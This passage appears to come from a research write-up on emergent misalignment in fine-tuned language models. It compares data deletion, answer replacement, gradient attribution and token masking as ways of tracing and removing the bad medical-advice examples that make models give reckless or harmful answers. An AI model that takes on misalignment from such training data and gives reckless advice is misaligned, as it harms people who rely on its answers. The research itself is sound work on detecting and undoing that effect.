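Deleting examples leaves every remaining medical answer bad, so on this account it should change nothing, and it changed very little. Replacing bad answers with correct ones gave results close to the prediction. The correct content seems to explain the improvement, because paraphrasing 10% of the bad answers without correcting them left the rate at 29.6%.

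Google DeepMind found the same contrast in Gemini 3 Flash, which tended to express doubt that the year was really 2026. The researchers trained it on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a newer Gemini model. For 734 of the prompts, an answer mentioned a date. Replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from other models removed the tendency, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

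Averaging can't fully explain these results. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, deleting half the data at random lowered misalignment by about a quarter even though the proportion of bad examples stayed the same, perhaps because the model trained for fewer steps. Well-chosen deletions can also reduce misalignment more than these results suggest. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the examples closest to toxic features in the model's activations reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than random removal or filtering with a language model judge.

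We should also expect redundancy under the hopeful reading. If all the bad examples push the model along one direction, they can easily substitute for one another. The direction would be easy to measure, but deleting the examples with the largest coordinates along it might have little effect. So a weak deletion result doesn't show that the features failed to capture the direction.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

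No published study seems to compare full, projected and adapter-only gradients on a model misaligned by a rank-one adapter. Yu and colleagues used a similar method, running some attribution methods on all 129.9 million adapter weights and others on projections to 256 numbers per module. But they were tracing invented facts, and the attribution methods also differed in other ways. Kachler and colleagues tested how well projections of different sizes preserve rankings, but only for adapter gradients and without a misaligned model.

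Epifano used the right kind of model and tried to find the harmful examples with gradients. Epifano deleted groups of 685 examples from the half-harmful training mixture, retrained, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce 71 harmful answers it had given before. Epifano judged each method by how well its summed scores for the groups correlated with these changes.

A regularised influence function did best on the ten groups used to develop the methods, with a correlation of 0.87, but its correlation was −0.05 on 20 fresh random groups. Plain gradient cosines did better on the fresh groups, at 0.27, but random scores could easily do as well.

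The test was probably too insensitive for this result to show that gradient attribution fails on a rank-one model. A random group of 685 examples contains about 343 bad ones, give or take 13, so the groups contained nearly the same amount of bad advice. Even the true labels correlated at only 0.04 with the measured changes. The changes also varied considerably when Epifano retrained with another seed, and 67 of the 71 target answers answered a single question about gender roles. The development groups differed more, because six of them were slices of an earlier gradient ranking. That may be why the scores did better there, although choosing the best method on only ten groups also inflates that method's result.

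In a second, more convincing test, Epifano replaced the answers in the 685 examples that the chosen gradient method ranked highest, and 25.1% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned. Replacing 685 random examples from the whole mixture gave 25.7%, and replacing those that a language model judged most harmful gave 22.3%. The gradient method's selection included 159 harmless examples, while the judge's included one. Scoring all the examples with every gradient method took 11.7 hours on an H100 GPU, while the judge cost a few dollars.

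Epifano also tried a "reckless advisor" direction extracted from contrasting prompts. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the advice more reckless, but the direction separated bad examples from harmless ones with an AUC of only 0.615. Its cosine with the rank-one adapters' vectors was about 0.03, compared with 0.014 for a random direction. These results are evidence against using that direction for attribution. Epifano didn't rank the examples by their coordinates along b aᵀ, although each trained adapter contained both vectors.

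Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, used a measure very close to that coordinate, but for single tokens. In a Llama model misaligned by an adapter trained on bad medical advice, they measured how much the adapter raised the log-probability of each token in the training answers. When only a small fraction of the adapter's update is applied, this increase is the token's coordinate along the update with the sign reversed. They ranked tokens using the full update, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from a quarter of the update.

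They then trained a smaller Llama model on the same text while ignoring the loss on the top-scoring 40% of tokens. Misalignment was 0.4%, compared with 8.6% for normal training and 8.0% when they ignored a random 40%. For a Qwen model, it was 0.1% instead of 4.5%. Many of the highest-scoring tokens in the Llama data, such as "completely" and "perfectly", expressed unwarranted certainty, and few were medical terms.

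This is the most encouraging result for the hopeful reading, because a score along the model's own update identified training signal whose removal nearly eliminated misalignment. Masking also avoids the redundancy problem, since it removes the signal from every example at once. But high-scoring tokens tended to be ones the original model had given low probability, so the targeted mask removed more of the total loss than the random one. The masked model was also much worse at predicting bad advice it hadn't seen, so it may have become less misaligned partly because it learned less overall. Masking random tokens with equally low probability would test this. Each condition had only one training run.

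A direct test could build on Epifano's set-up. With the adapter on a single matrix, it would be practical to compute four things for every bad example: the exact coordinate, the full gradient for that matrix, the adapter gradient and several projections. Ranking the examples by each and comparing the rankings would show, before any retraining, how much of the coordinate each feature preserves.

The retraining should then replace answers instead of deleting them. At 25%, Epifano's replacements lowered misalignment by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 11.2), while deletion lowered it by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval that included zero. Replacement removes the bad answer's gradient and adds the corrected answer's, so each example's score should be the difference between the two coordinates.

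Exact influence estimates would also help show whether the features are bad or the data is redundant. Quirke and colleagues' library includes MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC. If MAGIC's estimates showed large differences in influence between examples, and the cheap gradient features missed those differences, the features would be at fault. If MAGIC's estimates also showed only small differences, redundancy would be the better explanation.
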